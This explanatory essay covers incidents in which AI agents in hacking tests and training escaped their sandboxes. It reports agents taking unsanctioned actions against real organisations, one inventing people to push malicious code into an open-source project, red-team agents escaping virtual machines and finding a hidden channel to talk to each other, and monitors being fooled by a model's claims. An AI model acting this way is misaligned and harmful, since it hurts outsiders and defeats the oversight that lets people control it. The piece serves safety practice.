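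The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected a hacking exercise to the internet. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

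Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that rate is a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Some prompts also contained a mistake that made the task look impossible by permitted means, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

OpenAI's containment failed again on September 20 during training, in which models practise tasks in virtual environments much like those used for testing. According to Business Standard, a model in a supposedly offline environment got onto the web and reached another company's chatbot. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also lists Google among the companies with recent reports of AI misbehaviour.

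### Four causes of the incidents

The incidents look alike from the outside, but their causes call for different remedies.

| Cause | Where it occurred | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents defeated a working barrier | OpenAI's evaluation in July | Stronger barriers, and more than one |
| Someone configured a barrier wrongly | Both companies' tests at Irregular; OpenAI's training run in September | A check of the connection before each run |
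| Testers allowed live access | AISI's exercise | Narrower access, with monitoring during the run |
| Testers switched off normal safeguards | All the hacking tests above | Safeguards left on unless the test requires otherwise |

Switching off safeguards makes a model more likely to use an existing way out of the test. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

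OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it hadn't applied them to this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

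### Realism against isolation

The testers had reasons for the choices that went wrong. Developers switch off safeguards to find out what a model could do if someone got past them, and so decide how strong the safeguards must be. AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and because the agents had to download tools. Using live services also avoids the errors of simulated ones and removes some of the clues that models use to recognise a test. But a tester who wanted to prevent accidents would disconnect the model and leave every safeguard on.

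Making a simulation more convincing also makes a model more likely to mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's exercises contained realistic companies, so encountering one wasn't clear evidence to Claude that it had left the exercise. The false statement that Claude had no internet access made this worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the environment, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes misleading.

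Task difficulty creates a similar conflict. Testers need tasks that no model has solved to notice new abilities, but agents in several of these cases broke out of the intended scope after getting stuck. Anthropic asks its outside testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution. This is easy to confirm when the tester planted the weakness, but some ExploitGym tasks may have no known solution. OpenAI plans to train models on such tasks by rewarding them for asking for clarification or stopping safely.

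### Changes to the test environments

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23, the day it began its review. By August 31 it had resumed them under new rules, which it also applies to outside testers. Under these rules, the test environment has no internet access by default, someone verifies this before each evaluation, and a monitor can end a run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic decides on exceptions with its outside testers. By November it had also temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, as Ryan reports, and had added live monitoring to the web-search tests that still need a connection. At AISI, internet access used to be the default in such exercises, but staff must now justify it.

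OpenAI paused its frontier training after the September incident and resumed on October 1 without live internet access. Its statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), describes an "offline world", a stored copy of web material where models can still learn to search, browse and use applications.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment to find weaknesses. OpenAI had kept some connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and Business Standard reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines and found a hidden way to communicate with each other. OpenAI says they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. According to The Hans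 India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, the company has since repaired many of the weaknesses and combines several barriers with monitoring, so that an agent that gets past one barrier should meet another.

Like any other test, an attack test of this kind can miss weaknesses, because a clean result shows only that the current attackers found none. OpenAI acknowledges that more capable models may discover new ones. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, announced several further vulnerabilities on October 23, and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

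Telling capable agents to break out of a sandbox is also dangerous. Anthropic recommends doing this without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and instructing the agents to stop and report it if they escape.

### The cost of isolation

OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", so some evaluations may still need it. In a saved copy of the courier's website, the refund agent can read where a parcel was on Tuesday. It can't submit a claim and wait for the courier's answer, or notice that the parcel has arrived while the customer is still complaining. An agent that practised only on the copy may handle these situations badly after release, and the isolated test won't reveal the problem.

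Isolating a test also makes dangerous behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 case as a closed simulation, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so in about 30%, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They may simply recognise simulations, or they might also convince themselves that a real company is simulated and attack it. Testing them on a live target would help to settle the question, but no responsible developer could do that.

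Isolation also has practical drawbacks. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, an OpenAI security engineer said that training draws on many outside resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments. Steven Adler argued that disconnecting whole data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, "in Iowa or elsewhere", and doubted that this was worthwhile for one company acting alone. OpenAI's arrangement is less drastic because it cuts off the models but not their researchers.

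A developer could compromise by turning the safeguards off only in isolated tests, to measure the model's full ability, and keeping them on in tests that use live services. No test would then cover what the model could do if an attacker stole it, removed its safeguards and connected it to live services.

### Testing as a form of deployment

Testing a capable agent already amounts to deploying it, so the formula *p* × *n* × *h* applies. Testers raise the failure rate *p* by choosing hard tasks and removing safeguards, and they raise the number of uses *n* by running thousands of attempts. This is sensible while the harm per failure *h* is zero. But if the agent's actions affect anything outside the test environment, the same choices can make a test more harmful than a release.

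Suppose the shop runs 10,000 difficult conversations in which the agent makes a wrong payment 10% of the time. If the live payment tool is connected by mistake, the test costs 1,000 × $80 = $80,000, or 20 times the cost of the double-refund fault in a release without safeguards. Even a 1% chance of that mistake gives the test an expected cost of $800. The shop can reduce this at little expense by capping what the test account can pay and stopping the test as soon as a payment appears in the live ledger. Reviews between stages should therefore cover the tests as well as the release. OpenAI has made attack tests part of the safety cases it uses for training and evaluation.

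Testers can reply that incidents caught in testing show the safeguard is working. AISI says this is the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. IT Brief New Zealand quotes OpenAI making a similar argument, that limited internal use of its long-running model let the company find and fix gaps before expanding access. The reply has some force, because AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way, and without the test the behaviour might first have appeared where nobody was watching for it.

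But a test protects outsiders only if someone notices the failure and stops it before it reaches them. AISI came closest. Its staff ended the runs within an hour of the alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier and the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. OpenAI and Anthropic learned more from the records of accidents than from test results. OpenAI identified its agents' role only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Anthropic discovered the January break-in about seven months late, and it admits that its audits before release hadn't warned of misalignment this severe.

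Other developers can learn from such accidents only if someone publishes them. According to Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, the Hugging Face attack seemingly wouldn't count as a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. Redwood Research also believes that redactions removed important information from the account of the independent investigation. Still, publication did some good, because Anthropic looked for its own break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one.
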